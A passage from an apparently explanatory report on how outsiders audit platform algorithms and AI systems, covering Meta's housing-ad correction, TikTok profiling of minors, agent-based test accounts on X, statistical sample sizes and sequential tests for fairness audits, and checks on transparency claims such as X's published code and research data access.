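
The same evaluation, by Imana, Korolova, Heidemann and a fourth researcher, found weaknesses in the targets. The targets count impressions, not people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced if the eligible shares were equal. They also give every advert equal weight, however many people see it. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts from Meta's public archive, the largest 19% received almost 79% of the impressions. If housing adverts follow a similar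 pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though the researchers did not show that it had done this.

They then tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical adverts for 24 hours, with a budget of $20 each. One advert in each pair carried the "housing" label that turns the system on. The adverts were for products such as hair care, golf and insurance rather than housing, because Meta requires the label on housing adverts and can reject those without it. The two copies targeted separate but similar audiences so that they would not bid against each other.

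In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% for every unlabelled advert and below 10% for every labelled one. There was less variance to correct for sex, as 15 of the 18 unlabelled adverts were already below 5%. But the researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the labelled adverts. The test therefore shows that the system draws different adverts towards a common audience, but not that this audience matches the eligible one.

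The correction also reduced the labelled adverts' reach by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six detailed comparisons using the hair-care advert, both demographic groups saw less of it, so part of the greater equality came from showing the advert to fewer people.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, for which the settlement set no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-care advert as housing, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to black users. With a job or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% for the unlabelled version. The researchers tested only one advert on three audiences, but the results contradict the assumption that the system works equally well for housing, jobs and credit.

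The settlement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended that oversight, Meta no longer has to report to a reviewer, and buying adverts is the main way for outsiders to check whether it still corrects its housing adverts.

### Minors and advertising on TikTok

Paired adverts show who receives a given advert. Solarova and colleagues instead paired users, to find out which adverts a given kind of user receives. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms to show minors adverts based on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. But under the Act, only content that someone pays the platform to promote counts as an advert, so the ban does not cover a video that a brand pays an influencer to make.

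In December 2025 the researchers ran eight TikTok accounts through internet connections in Germany. They paired the accounts by sex and interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics). In each pair, one account had a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. After a day of training, the accounts browsed for an hour a day for ten days. A language model judged whether each video matched the account's interest. The accounts watched matching videos to the end, liked and saved them, and skipped the rest. The researchers excluded the politics pair because both accounts had drifted into narrow streams of material, including AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, that the researchers' software could not classify reliably.

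The other six accounts were shown 7,095 videos. Another AI model classified 1,346 of them as advertising, and its categories matched manual checks of 113 videos about nine times in ten. The researchers measured profiling as the share of an account's adverts that matched its interest, minus the share on the same topic among adverts shown to the other accounts in its age group. For example, 136 of the 148 influencer and brand promotions shown to the minor interested in beauty were about beauty (92%), compared with 5 of the 89 shown to the other two minors (6%), so the profiling effect was 86 percentage points.

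| Interest | Adverts bought from TikTok: minor | Adverts bought from TikTok: adult | Influencer and brand promotions: minor | Influencer and brand promotions: adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | −24 | +16 | +86 | +60 |
| Fitness | none shown | +10 | +84 | +67 |
| Gaming | +33 | +14 | +93 | +87 |

TikTok showed the three minors only 28 bought adverts in total, compared with 515 for the adults. This fits the company's legal duty, although 28 adverts are too few to rule out profiling. The influencer and brand promotions, most of them unlabelled, closely matched the minors' interests.

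Solarova and colleagues emphasise that profiling of these promotions for minors was five to eight times as strong as profiling of bought adverts for adults, but this compares two different systems. Promotions shown to adults also followed their interests closely, as the last column shows, and every account had been liking videos on its topic. The audit therefore shows that promotions reach minors through TikTok's ordinary personalised recommendations, which is enough to support the argument that the law has a gap, but it does not show that TikTok singles out minors for them.

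The simulated teenagers were quite crude. Each had a new account and a single interest, used a desktop browser and signalled its age only through a date of birth. Each combination of age and interest also had only one account, so a quirk of that account could look like an effect of age.

### AI agents as test users

Real users do not like every video on a favourite topic, so Morosini and colleagues tried to make artificial users less predictable by letting a language model, GPT-4o, decide whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. They wrote 14 personas based on census data and political surveys, and ran 80 accounts for each, 1,120 in all, on X from the day of the US presidential election, 5 November 2024, to 28 November.

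For each persona, 20 accounts had profiles that matched the persona. Three further groups of 20 had profiles that gave X a different age, sex or location, while the agent's instructions stayed the same. For example, an agent told to behave like a young progressive could have an older person's date of birth in its profile. This design separates the effect of age from that of behaviour, which is hard to do with real users because older people also behave differently from younger ones.

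Each account also browsed X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Toxic posts were 39% more common in the algorithmic feed, making up about 5.4% of posts compared with 3.9% in the chronological feed. Right-leaning posts were 23% more common in the algorithmic feed, while the difference for left-leaning posts was small enough to be due to chance. For left-leaning agents, the algorithmic feed had 80% more toxic posts than the chronological feed, but there was no clear increase for right-leaning agents. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so these figures combine the effects of choosing posts from a wider pool and ranking them.

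Changing the stated age, sex or location made little difference on average. Two of 18 average effects looked significant, but neither was after correction for multiple testing. When the researchers examined the personas separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance would produce. Overall tests also indicated that the effects differed between personas, sometimes in opposite directions. Because each group had only 20 accounts, the researchers treat this part as exploratory and do not rely on any single effect.

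The researchers also don't know how closely GPT-4o imitates people on social media. Their prompt pushed the agents to act on at least one post in five, and all the accounts were new, so X may have relied more on profile details than it would for established users. They argue that they can compare signals without a faithful imitation, because if GPT-4o likes too many angry posts, it does so whatever age the profile gives, and the error cancels out when they subtract one group's results from another's. The error cancels only if it adds the same amount to both groups, which it would not do if X responds to many likes differently for a supposed 25-year-old than for a supposed 55-year-old.

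### Artificial users and real ones

Critics object that audits that use automated accounts measure how a platform treats artificial users. Efstratiou and colleagues report a related criticism, that recommendation algorithms largely reflect users' past choices. An auditor who ignores users' behaviour can't tell how much of a feed comes from the algorithm and how much from those choices.

How much these objections matter depends on the claim. "TikTok does not profile minors for bought adverts" is a claim about a difference in treatment, so auditors can test it with simulated accounts that differ only in age, provided the accounts behave realistically enough to trigger personalisation. Donated data would be weaker evidence, because real 16-year-olds and 20-year-olds differ in many other ways. To test a claim that German teenagers rarely see unlabelled promotions, auditors would have to collect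 the feeds of real teenagers. Simulated accounts can't settle that claim, however many they run.

Some studies base their artificial users on real behaviour. Efstratiou and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Hosseinmardi and colleagues used pairs of automated accounts on YouTube. One account in each pair behaved like a real user, while the other followed YouTube's recommendations at random. The difference between them helps separate the algorithm's influence from the user's preferences.

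Escher and colleagues based their accounts on earlier fieldwork with families in Bishkek. They tested both search and recommendations because they had seen children find videos both ways. When they repeated the audit in Algeria without such fieldwork, YouTube mostly recommended Quran recitations rather than the French-language videos they were looking for. They concluded that they could not interpret the result without knowing what local people were worried about.

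Auditors can also check whether different methods agree. Studies of donated Twitter feeds from 2023 and of AI agents on X in 2024 both found that the algorithm gave right-leaning material more exposure, for users on both the left and the right. The two studies are unlikely to share the same error, because the first relied on unrepresentative volunteers and the second on artificial users, although the platform changed between them. An audit of TikTok could combine the methods by asking teenagers to donate viewing histories and replaying each one through two new accounts that differ only in stated age.

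## How many observations an audit needs

Chance affects every audit that relies on a sample, whether the auditor collects feeds, submits test résumés or counts real applicants. Take the hiring tool that selected 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 80 of 200 from group B, a gap of 0.10. For two separate groups of people, the calculation is:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.0495

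95% interval = 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.0495, or about 0.003 to 0.197

The auditor can conclude that the tool probably favours group A, because the interval excludes zero, but can say little about how strongly. True gaps of 1 point and 19 points are both compatible with the data. If the tool had selected one more person from group B, the interval would have included zero. The impact ratio of 0.80 is equally uncertain, with an interval from about 0.64 to just under 1, so the tool's narrow pass under the four-fifths convention could easily be luck.

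The interval matters only if the claim extends beyond the people counted. If the employer claims just that it selected these 400 applicants at equal rates, the gap is exactly 10 points and the claim is false. If the claim is about applicants in general, the 400 are a sample, and the auditor also has to check whether they resemble the rest, because the interval does not account for any difference between them.

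### Planning the sample

The power of an audit is the probability that it will detect a gap of a given size, if the gap exists. With 200 people per group and true selection rates of 50% and 40%, the power is only about 52%, so nearly half of such audits would miss the gap. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for choosing the sample size in advance. For equal groups, a 5% significance level and 80% power, it becomes:

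people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the selection rates the auditor expects, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the power. To detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%, the auditor needs 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group. Detecting a difference between 50% and 45% takes about 1,560 per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

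An audit needs more observations when the groups differ in size. If the auditor takes applicants as they arrive and only a tenth belong to group B, detecting the 10-point gap takes about 2,100 applicants in total instead of 770. An auditor who chooses the inputs can avoid the problem by sampling the smaller group more heavily. Audits that use matched résumés usually need even smaller samples, because a tool gives both résumés in most pairs the same answer.

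Comparing error rates tends to require a larger sample than comparing selection rates, because each error rate is calculated from only some of the people tested. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people to compare true positive rates (100% minus the false negative rate) as to compare selection rates.

### Showing that a gap is small enough

An audit that finds no significant gap has not shown that the tool is fair. Suppose the tool selects exactly 100 of 200 applicants from each group. The measured gap is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.098 to 0.098, so the true gap could still be 9 percentage points. A company could get a reassuring result by commissioning a small audit.

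*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence testing, which reverses the starting assumption. The auditor presumes that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and passes the model only if the data contradict this. With a tolerance of 5 points, the auditor runs one test against a gap of +5 or more and another against a gap of −5 or less. If both tests use the 5% level, the model passes when the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5. With 200 people per group and equal selection rates, that interval is about ±8 points, so the model doesn't pass. Even with a measured gap of zero, it can't pass until the audit has about 540 people per group.

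Equivalence testing also works better with very large samples. With 100,000 applicants per group, selection rates of 50% and 49% differ significantly, so an ordinary test would flag the tool. An equivalence test would pass it because the gap is clearly below 5 points.

The table gives the approximate sample sizes for 80% power.

| What the auditor wants to show | True selection rates | People per group |
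|---|---|---|
| There is a gap | 50% and 40% | 385 |
| There is a gap | 50% and 45% | 1,560 |
| The gap exceeds 5 points | 50% and 40% | 1,540 |
| The gap is below 5 points | 50% and 50% | 1,710 |

The starting assumption depends on who bears the burden of proof. Singh and colleagues think external auditors should presume fairness, so that rejecting the presumption shows the model is unfair, and that internal auditors may prefer the reverse. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* puts the burden on the firm, at least when a regulator is checking compliance. Both positions are reasonable, since an auditor who publicly accuses a company should have to show a violation, while a company that advertises its fairness should have to demonstrate that the gap is small. If the auditor publishes the interval, readers can apply either standard.

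The stakes also affect how cautious a test for violations should be. According to *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), an auditor who certifies a violation needs to limit the risk of a false accusation for every gap within the tolerance, while one who is only screening should put more weight on detecting gaps just beyond it. A positive screening result is therefore a reason to run a larger audit, not to announce a violation. The tolerance can also allow a larger gap in one direction than in the other, and *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) gives a test for such intervals.

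### Testing as the data arrive

Applicants may arrive over many months, and some queries cost money, so an auditor wants to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Repeating an ordinary test every week and stopping at the first significant result is not valid, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, tried this on credit and census data, and the false alarm rate rose far above the intended level.

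Their alternative treats the audit as a series of bets against the tool's fairness. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1. In each round the auditor chooses a stake, then observes one outcome from each group, counting 1 for a selected applicant and 0 for a rejected one, and updates the wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (outcome for A − outcome for B))

A positive stake is a bet that the tool favours group A. The auditor rejects the claim that the tool is fair when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. Here are five rounds with a stake of 0.2.

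| Round | Applicant from A | Applicant from B | Multiply by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected | Rejected | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Selected | Selected | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Selected | Rejected | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | Rejected | Selected | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 5 | Selected | Rejected | 1.2 | 1.38 |

If the tool selects both groups at the same rate, gains and losses balance on average in every round, so the auditor's expected wealth stays at 1. If an auditor who stops on reaching 20 did so in more than 5% of audits of fair tools, the average final wealth would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, because wealth in the other audits cannot be negative. That would contradict the expected wealth of 1, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. This bound, Ville's inequality, covers the whole audit, so the auditor can check the wealth after every pair and stop at any point, as long as they choose each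 stake before seeing the outcomes it applies to.

With true rates of 50% and 40%, the best fixed stake is 0.2, and the auditor needs about 300 pairs on average. With rates of 50% and 20%, the best stake is 0.6, and the auditor needs a little over 30. Real auditors don't know the gap in advance, so Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake after each round using the earlier outcomes, which requires somewhat more pairs. To allow for a tolerance, the auditor subtracts it from the difference in each round, plays one game for each direction of bias, and rejects if the wealth in either game reaches 2/α, which is 40 when α is 0.05.

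Low wealth does not show that the tool is fair, however long the audit has run. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) uses a different sequential test, which can find a violation, find compliance, or run out of queries without a conclusion. After each query, the auditor takes the best explanation with a gap above the tolerance and the best one with a gap within it, and compares how well they fit the data. The researchers audited income-prediction models 20 times each, with a tolerance of 5 points and at most 4,000 queries. They compared auditors who saw only the decisions with auditors who saw each person's score, or the logit, the raw number a model computes before converting it to a probability.

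| Dataset | Gap in selection rates | Mean queries: decisions only | Mean queries: scores | Mean queries: logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian census survey | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, a standard benchmark | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

A score can give an auditor more information per query than a yes-or-no decision, which doesn't show whether someone passed easily or only just. But scores did not consistently reduce the number of queries needed. When auditors compared true positive rates on the Adult data, where the gaps were 7.5 and 8.2 points, they often failed to reach a conclusion, whichever of the three kinds of access they had. With decisions alone, they failed in 70% to 80% of runs.

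Auditors who use scores also test a slightly different claim. If every man scores 71, every woman scores 69 and the pass mark is 70, their average scores differ by 2 points but their selection rates differ by 100 percentage points. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore had to set separate tolerances for scores and logits, and part of the reduction in observations may come from the values they chose. Their stopping rule also lacks the exact protection against false alarms that the betting method has.

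### Choosing the next query

An auditor using a random sample needs four times as many queries to halve the error of an estimate. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) studied whether an auditor could use fewer queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers.

In simple cases the auditor needs far fewer queries. Suppose a tool accepts everyone with at least a certain number of years' experience, and the auditor knows the cut-off is somewhere from 1 to 32. Submitting an applicant with 16 years rules out half the possibilities, and five such queries find the exact cut-off. If the auditor also knows how much experience the applicants in each group have, they can then calculate the selection rates. Yan and Zhang proved a similar result for linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. If the features follow bell-shaped distributions,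 the number of queries grows roughly with the number of features and hardly at all with the precision required.

The auditor must know what kind of model the company uses, and learns how the tool works, which the company may consider a trade secret. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* proposes avoiding this with queries that compare members of different groups without revealing the whole model. It also settles the question Yan and Zhang left open of how many queries active auditing needs, and extends the answer to more than two groups.

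More flexible models can remove the advantage of active auditing altogether. Five queries were enough in the example because a tool that accepted an applicant with 16 years' experience was certain to accept one with 17. If the tool could accept an applicant with 16 years, reject one with 17 and accept one with 18, the auditor would learn nothing from each answer about any other applicant. The number of applicants the auditor chose from each group would then matter, but which ones would not.

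Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that no audit strategy beats random sampling for models able to fit any pattern of answers. Their theorem concerns a demanding guarantee about how far the fairness gap could move if the company replaced its model after the audit with one that gave the same answers on the audit set.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the auditor queries 100 from each. The tool accepts 50 of those from group A and 40 from group B. A replacement tool that keeps these 200 decisions could accept the other 900 people in group A and nobody else in group B. The acceptance rates would then be 95% and 4%, a gap (A minus B) of +91 points. It could also do the reverse, for a gap of −89 points. The possible gaps span 180 points, whichever 100 people the auditor picks from each group. In general, the span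 is 2 minus the audited share of each group, here 2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.8. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) confirms that a larger audit reduces the room for such changes but does not eliminate it.

A random audit is still useful despite the theorem, because the same 200 queries estimate the gap of the model that answered them, at 10 points plus or minus 14. Yan and Zhang showed that even for this easier task, in some cases with sufficiently complex models, no strategy does much better than random sampling.

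Real models are usually more regular than these worst cases. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) reports substantial savings over three simpler sampling methods in two case studies with language models. In Godinot and colleagues' experiments, linear models left little room for manipulation on the larger datasets, while some tree-based models left almost the maximum. An auditor of a large model can reasonably use active queries to save money, but should keep a random sample as a check, because the sample's margin of error doesn't depend on assumptions about the model. Neither method helps if the provider gives auditors different answers from everyone else.

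### Many groups at once

If an auditor splits 4,000 applicants into 60 groups by race, sex and age, each group has 67 people on average, and some have far fewer. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme the outcomes in a group of a given size must be before they count as evidence of bias.

If a tool rejects half of all applicants, it would reject all four members of a group by chance about 6% of the time, so no outcome for a group of four can be significant at the 5% level. If the tool rejects 80% of all applicants, rejecting every member of a group is significant only if the group has at least 14 people.

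Subgroup samples are often too small. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which compares two kinds of clinical prediction model, found that only 57 of 156 patient subgroups were large enough for the comparison. The largest estimated difference was in a subgroup whose estimate was very uncertain. This is typical, because small groups are more likely to produce extreme results by chance. Ranking gaps by size therefore tends to put small groups at the top, even though the most statistically significant gaps tend to be in large groups.

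Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, audited 15 attributes, such as race and insurance status, across 16 diseases, using artificial patient data in which they knew the true disparities. The number of significant results for an attribute had a correlation of 0.56 with the size of its gap, which rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the audit could have detected. They also point out that a clean result looks the same whether there is no disparity, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. An audit report should therefore state the smallest detectable gap next to each group's result.

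Sixty tests at the 5% level would also produce about three false alarms on average, even if the tool were perfectly fair. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. It also requires a larger sample. Detecting a difference between 50% and 40% would take about 860 people per group instead of 385. Roy and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged. That is adequate for deciding which groups to investigate further, but an auditor who accuses a company of discriminating against a particular group should meet the stricter Bonferroni standard.

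In a betting audit, the Bonferroni correction raises the target wealth from 1/α to k/α, where k is the number of groups. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares this with other ways to combine the evidence. With ten groups and α = 5%, the ordinary target is 20 and the Bonferroni target is 200. If the auditor's wealth is 1.5 in every group, every group is far below 200, but the product of the ten values is 58, well above 20. If the wealth is 250 in one group and 0.5 in the other nine, the product is only about 0.5, but the average is 25, which is also above 20. Multiplying therefore works best when the tool is slightly unfair to many groups, and averaging when it is very unfair to a few.

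An auditor seldom knows which situation to expect, so Bharti and colleagues suggest adding half the product to half the average. In their simulations with 250 streams of data, this combination was nearly as fast as the better method in each situation. Multiplying is valid only if the groups' data are independent, and they are not independent if the auditor compares every group with the same reference applicants. Reaching the target shows only that the tool mistreats at least one group, so the auditor needs further tests to find out which ones.

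### Pooling several auditors' counts

If no single auditor has enough data, several can combine theirs. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes hospitals, employers or civil society groups that each query the same language model with their own confidential records. Each organization shares only four numbers: how many people it submitted from each of the two groups being compared, and how many in each received a positive decision.

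The auditors should add up these counts rather than average their separate gaps. Suppose one auditor submits 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, and the model accepts 60% of each group. A second auditor submits 20 from A and 80 from B, and the model accepts 20% of each. Each auditor finds no gap, but the combined rates are 52% for A and 28% for B, a gap of 24 points. The combined figure is correct for a claim about overall selection rates. If the two auditors had tested different kinds of job, their separate results would still be worth publishing, because they would show that the gap comes from which jobs people apply for.

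Pooling also lets a dishonest participant corrupt the result. In an experiment on a model that labels comments about religious groups as toxic, the true gap was −0.23, but twenty honest auditors and two who invented their counts produced an estimate small enough for the model to pass as fair. Biswas and colleagues propose having auditors report in rounds, each with a fixed number of queries, and giving less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. When 23% of the auditors were dishonest, this method kept the error between 0.02 and 0.05, compared with up to 0.26 for standard methods of handling outliers.

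An error of 0.05 is still as large as a 5-point tolerance, and models close to the limit were the hardest to judge correctly. The defence also assumes that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate, but a company that had recruited several of them would have good reason to coordinate them.

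## Testing claims of transparency

An auditor can test a fairness claim by counting outcomes, but testing a transparency claim requires comparing what the company has disclosed with how the system works. Most transparency claims concern published code, data offered to researchers, controls said to change what users see, or explanations given to users.

| What the company offers | Typical claim | How an outsider can test it |
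|---|---|---|
| Published code | Anyone can see how the feed ranks posts | Trace the feed back through the code and list what is missing |
| Data for researchers | Researchers can retrieve the platform's public posts | Record what test accounts see, then request the same posts |
| User controls | Pressing "Not Interested" reduces similar videos | Give identical accounts different signals and compare their feeds |
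| Explanations | "We rejected you because your savings are low" | Look for someone with the same savings whom the company accepted |

### What a disclosure score measures

A company's published statement can be false, or it can be true but leave out the important part. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known score of AI companies' openness, mostly measures whether a company has published a statement. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), used 100 indicators to score 13 companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products.

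One indicator is whether the company discloses the energy it used to build its model. A company could satisfy this with a wrong figure, and an outsider would need electricity records, or details of the hardware and training time, to check it. Under other indicators, companies get credit for disclosures that make checking easier, such as the code and prompts needed to repeat their own tests. Another indicator covers disclosure of how much a model's training data overlaps with the questions used to test it, since the model may have memorised the answers. No company disclosed this adequately.

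In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the 2025 edition was the first with new indicators, and the team made several of them harder to satisfy. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

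Outsiders can sometimes test a company's claims even if its score is low. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26, although both let anyone download their models' weights. An auditor can run many tests on a downloaded model without the company's help, but releasing the weights satisfies only one of the 100 indicators.

### Published code: the audit of X

Auditors rarely read source code. A 2025 review of 176 studies that audited algorithms found only one that did. X gave auditors an unusual opportunity to do so by publishing much of its recommendation code. When it first did this, on 31 March 2023, Elon Musk wrote that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

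In an audit published in November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the version that X released in September 2025. It has about 615,000 lines, spread over dozens of services. Reading them all would be impractical, and would still miss any settings that X keeps elsewhere. The researchers therefore worked backwards from the feed, in five steps:

1. List the components that X's help pages and staff describe as live or recently changed.
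2. Start at the code that assembles the "For You" feed, and follow its connections to each component.
3. Check reachability, which means setting aside any code that the feed never calls.
4. Trace each piece of information a component uses back to its source, until the trail ends or leaves the published code.
5. Classify each component, and record a "dead-end" wherever running code depends on something X did not publish.

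They used the AI model Claude to locate definitions and trace references, and verified the results themselves.

Without the reachability check, an auditor could have wrongly accused X of concealing settings that the current feed doesn't use. X had rebuilt the feed in 2025 but left older code in place, and that code refers to 36 settings that the release no longer defines, including switches for filtering out posts from "competitor" accounts.

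Bekavac and Mayer sorted the remaining components into four classes.

| Class | What X published | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | The rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old before scoring |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The penalty for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III. Interface only | A call to an outside service or model | The model that predicts how a viewer will react to a post |
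| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into X's recommendations |

When X scores a reply written by someone the viewer doesn't follow, an unpublished model estimates the probability of each of 15 reactions, such as a like or a reply. The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. It then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving about 56% of the original score. These are default values, and X may use others.

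The weights determine which posts rank highest. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of liking post B and a 3% chance of replying to it. If likes and replies count equally, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.07. In documentation from 2023, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like, which would put B ahead by 0.85 to 0.37. In the 2025 release, all 30 weights default to zero, which would give every post a score of zero. An outsider therefore can't work out the order of the feed, even with the prediction model.

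The audit found 13 dead ends. Four concern the models and scores used in ranking. Three concern Grok, X's language model, which can label posts as spam or low quality by criteria that X has not published. Another four involve lists, account labels and a video product that X maintains outside the release. The last two are the weights and the switches that determine which components run.

The 2025 release therefore falls well short of Musk's statement. A reader can make a few predictions from it, for example that the main ranking will exclude posts from last week, but can't predict which of two recent posts a user will see first. The release also goes out of date quickly. Musk said in 2023 that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but this repository has had only two substantial updates since its first publication.

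The code is more useful for deciding what to ask. In 2023 it multiplied the scores of posts from authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status as an input. An auditor with a right to request data could ask X to score the same posts with the checkmark switched on and off. Grok can also label a post's politics as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label doesn't affect recommendations. Nothing in the release contradicts that, but services that X has not published could still use the label.

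X may have since closed some of these gaps. It published a rewritten version in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse, and released more code that August. Even a complete release would not show whether X runs the code it published, but cryptographic proofs may help to verify this.

### Data offered to researchers

EU law requires large platforms to give researchers access to publicly accessible data. TikTok and Meta do this mainly through research interfaces, which let approved researchers request posts and information about them. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much of a user's feed these interfaces return.

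The researchers ran one test account on Instagram from July to November 2024, before and during the US presidential election, and one on TikTok in January and February 2025, around the German federal election. Both accounts mainly liked political posts. Software saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, over 4,000 posts. Between March and June 2025, the researchers tried to retrieve the same posts through the research interfaces. The test accounts didn't need to behave like real people, because the study compared two ways of obtaining the same post.

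| | TikTok, "For You" feed | Instagram, "Explore" feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the interface returned | About 75% | About 50% |
| Data fields available for a post | 17% | 42% |

The figures for data fields rest on little evidence. Instagram sent 236 fields to the browser for a single post, and Meta's interface offered 100 of them. The TikTok figure comes from July 2023, when other researchers counted 186 fields and found that the interface offered 32. Many fields may be trivial, but the names of the missing Instagram fields suggest that they include moderation decisions, limits on sharing and signs that AI generated the content, all of which an auditor would want when investigating how Instagram handles misinformation.

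The time lag strongly affects the coverage rates. The researchers checked three times whether the TikTok posts were still online. About 18% had gone by 17 February 2025, and about 23% by 4 March. That is close to the 25% that the research interface failed to return, so much of TikTok's shortfall may be posts that had disappeared from the platform rather than live posts withheld from researchers. The audit can't separate the two exactly because the interfaces don't show why a post is missing.

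Losing deleted posts still biases research. On 4 March, 54% of the political posts were online, compared with 79% of the others. Political posts made up about 9.7% of the original TikTok feed, but a researcher who counted only the posts still online would put their share at about 6.8%. Many of the missing posts were popular. Between a third and two-fifths of them had more than 100,000 plays, depending on the date of the check.

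The Instagram rate partly reflects a rule that Meta has since changed. For much of the study period, Meta gave full data access only for accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the posts came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the limit to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. Those limits would exclude about 11% and 2% of the same posts, so an audit today might find much better coverage. But the researchers ran their queries after the first change, so the follower limit may not explain the whole gap. They also had to match Instagram posts mainly by caption, because Meta's interface uses its own identifiers, and any match they missed would have lowered the rate.

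Neither rate covers Stories or live broadcasts, which the test accounts did not collect. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the interfaces return neither type of post, because both disappear before researchers can access them. A new TikTok video can take up to 48 hours to appear in the interface, so one that TikTok removes within a day may never appear.

Quotas may also prevent researchers from retrieving all the data that is available. Meta allows them to make 1,000 queries and retrieve 500,000 comments a week. The ten most discussed posts in the sample had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments each, so retrieving the comments on a single post could take several weeks.

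The study used only one politically focused account on each platform, so it can't estimate coverage for users in general. It does refute any claim that the interfaces gave researchers everything ordinary users could see.

### Controls that are supposed to change the feed

TikTok users can mark a video as "Not Interested" to see fewer like it. Some users report that this doesn't work, but they can't know what their feed would have looked like if they hadn't pressed the button. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* by copying accounts.

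The researchers' software recorded the messages that TikTok's phone app sends about which videos have been watched or skipped on an account. It then sent the same history to TikTok on behalf of new accounts. To check that this worked, the researchers copied an account used to watch cooking videos and requested the next 200 videos for the original, four copies and three unused accounts. The copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than the unused accounts.

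In the main test, the researchers had an account search for a topic, watch 25 of the results and browse 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. When the topic was cooking, cooking videos made up 44.5% of the feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The shares were 44.5% and 1.5% for sports betting, and 38% and 1.5% for fitness. The researchers then made copies of the account and had each copy react differently to the next 200 videos.

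In a first experiment with cooking videos, two copies kept watching them, two skipped them and two marked them as "Not Interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the copies that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. The last figure did not differ significantly from the share in feeds without personalisation. The button had this effect even though those copies watched each cooking video before marking it, and watching alone would normally signal interest.

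The button's advantage over skipping was less consistent in the full study, which had five runs for each of the three topics. The advantage was statistically significant in 10 of the 15 runs.

Kaplan and colleagues then tested what happens when a user goes back to watching the topic. Some copies resumed watching while others continued to skip or press the button. The researchers called it a "relapse" if the copies that resumed received significantly more videos on the topic.

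| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
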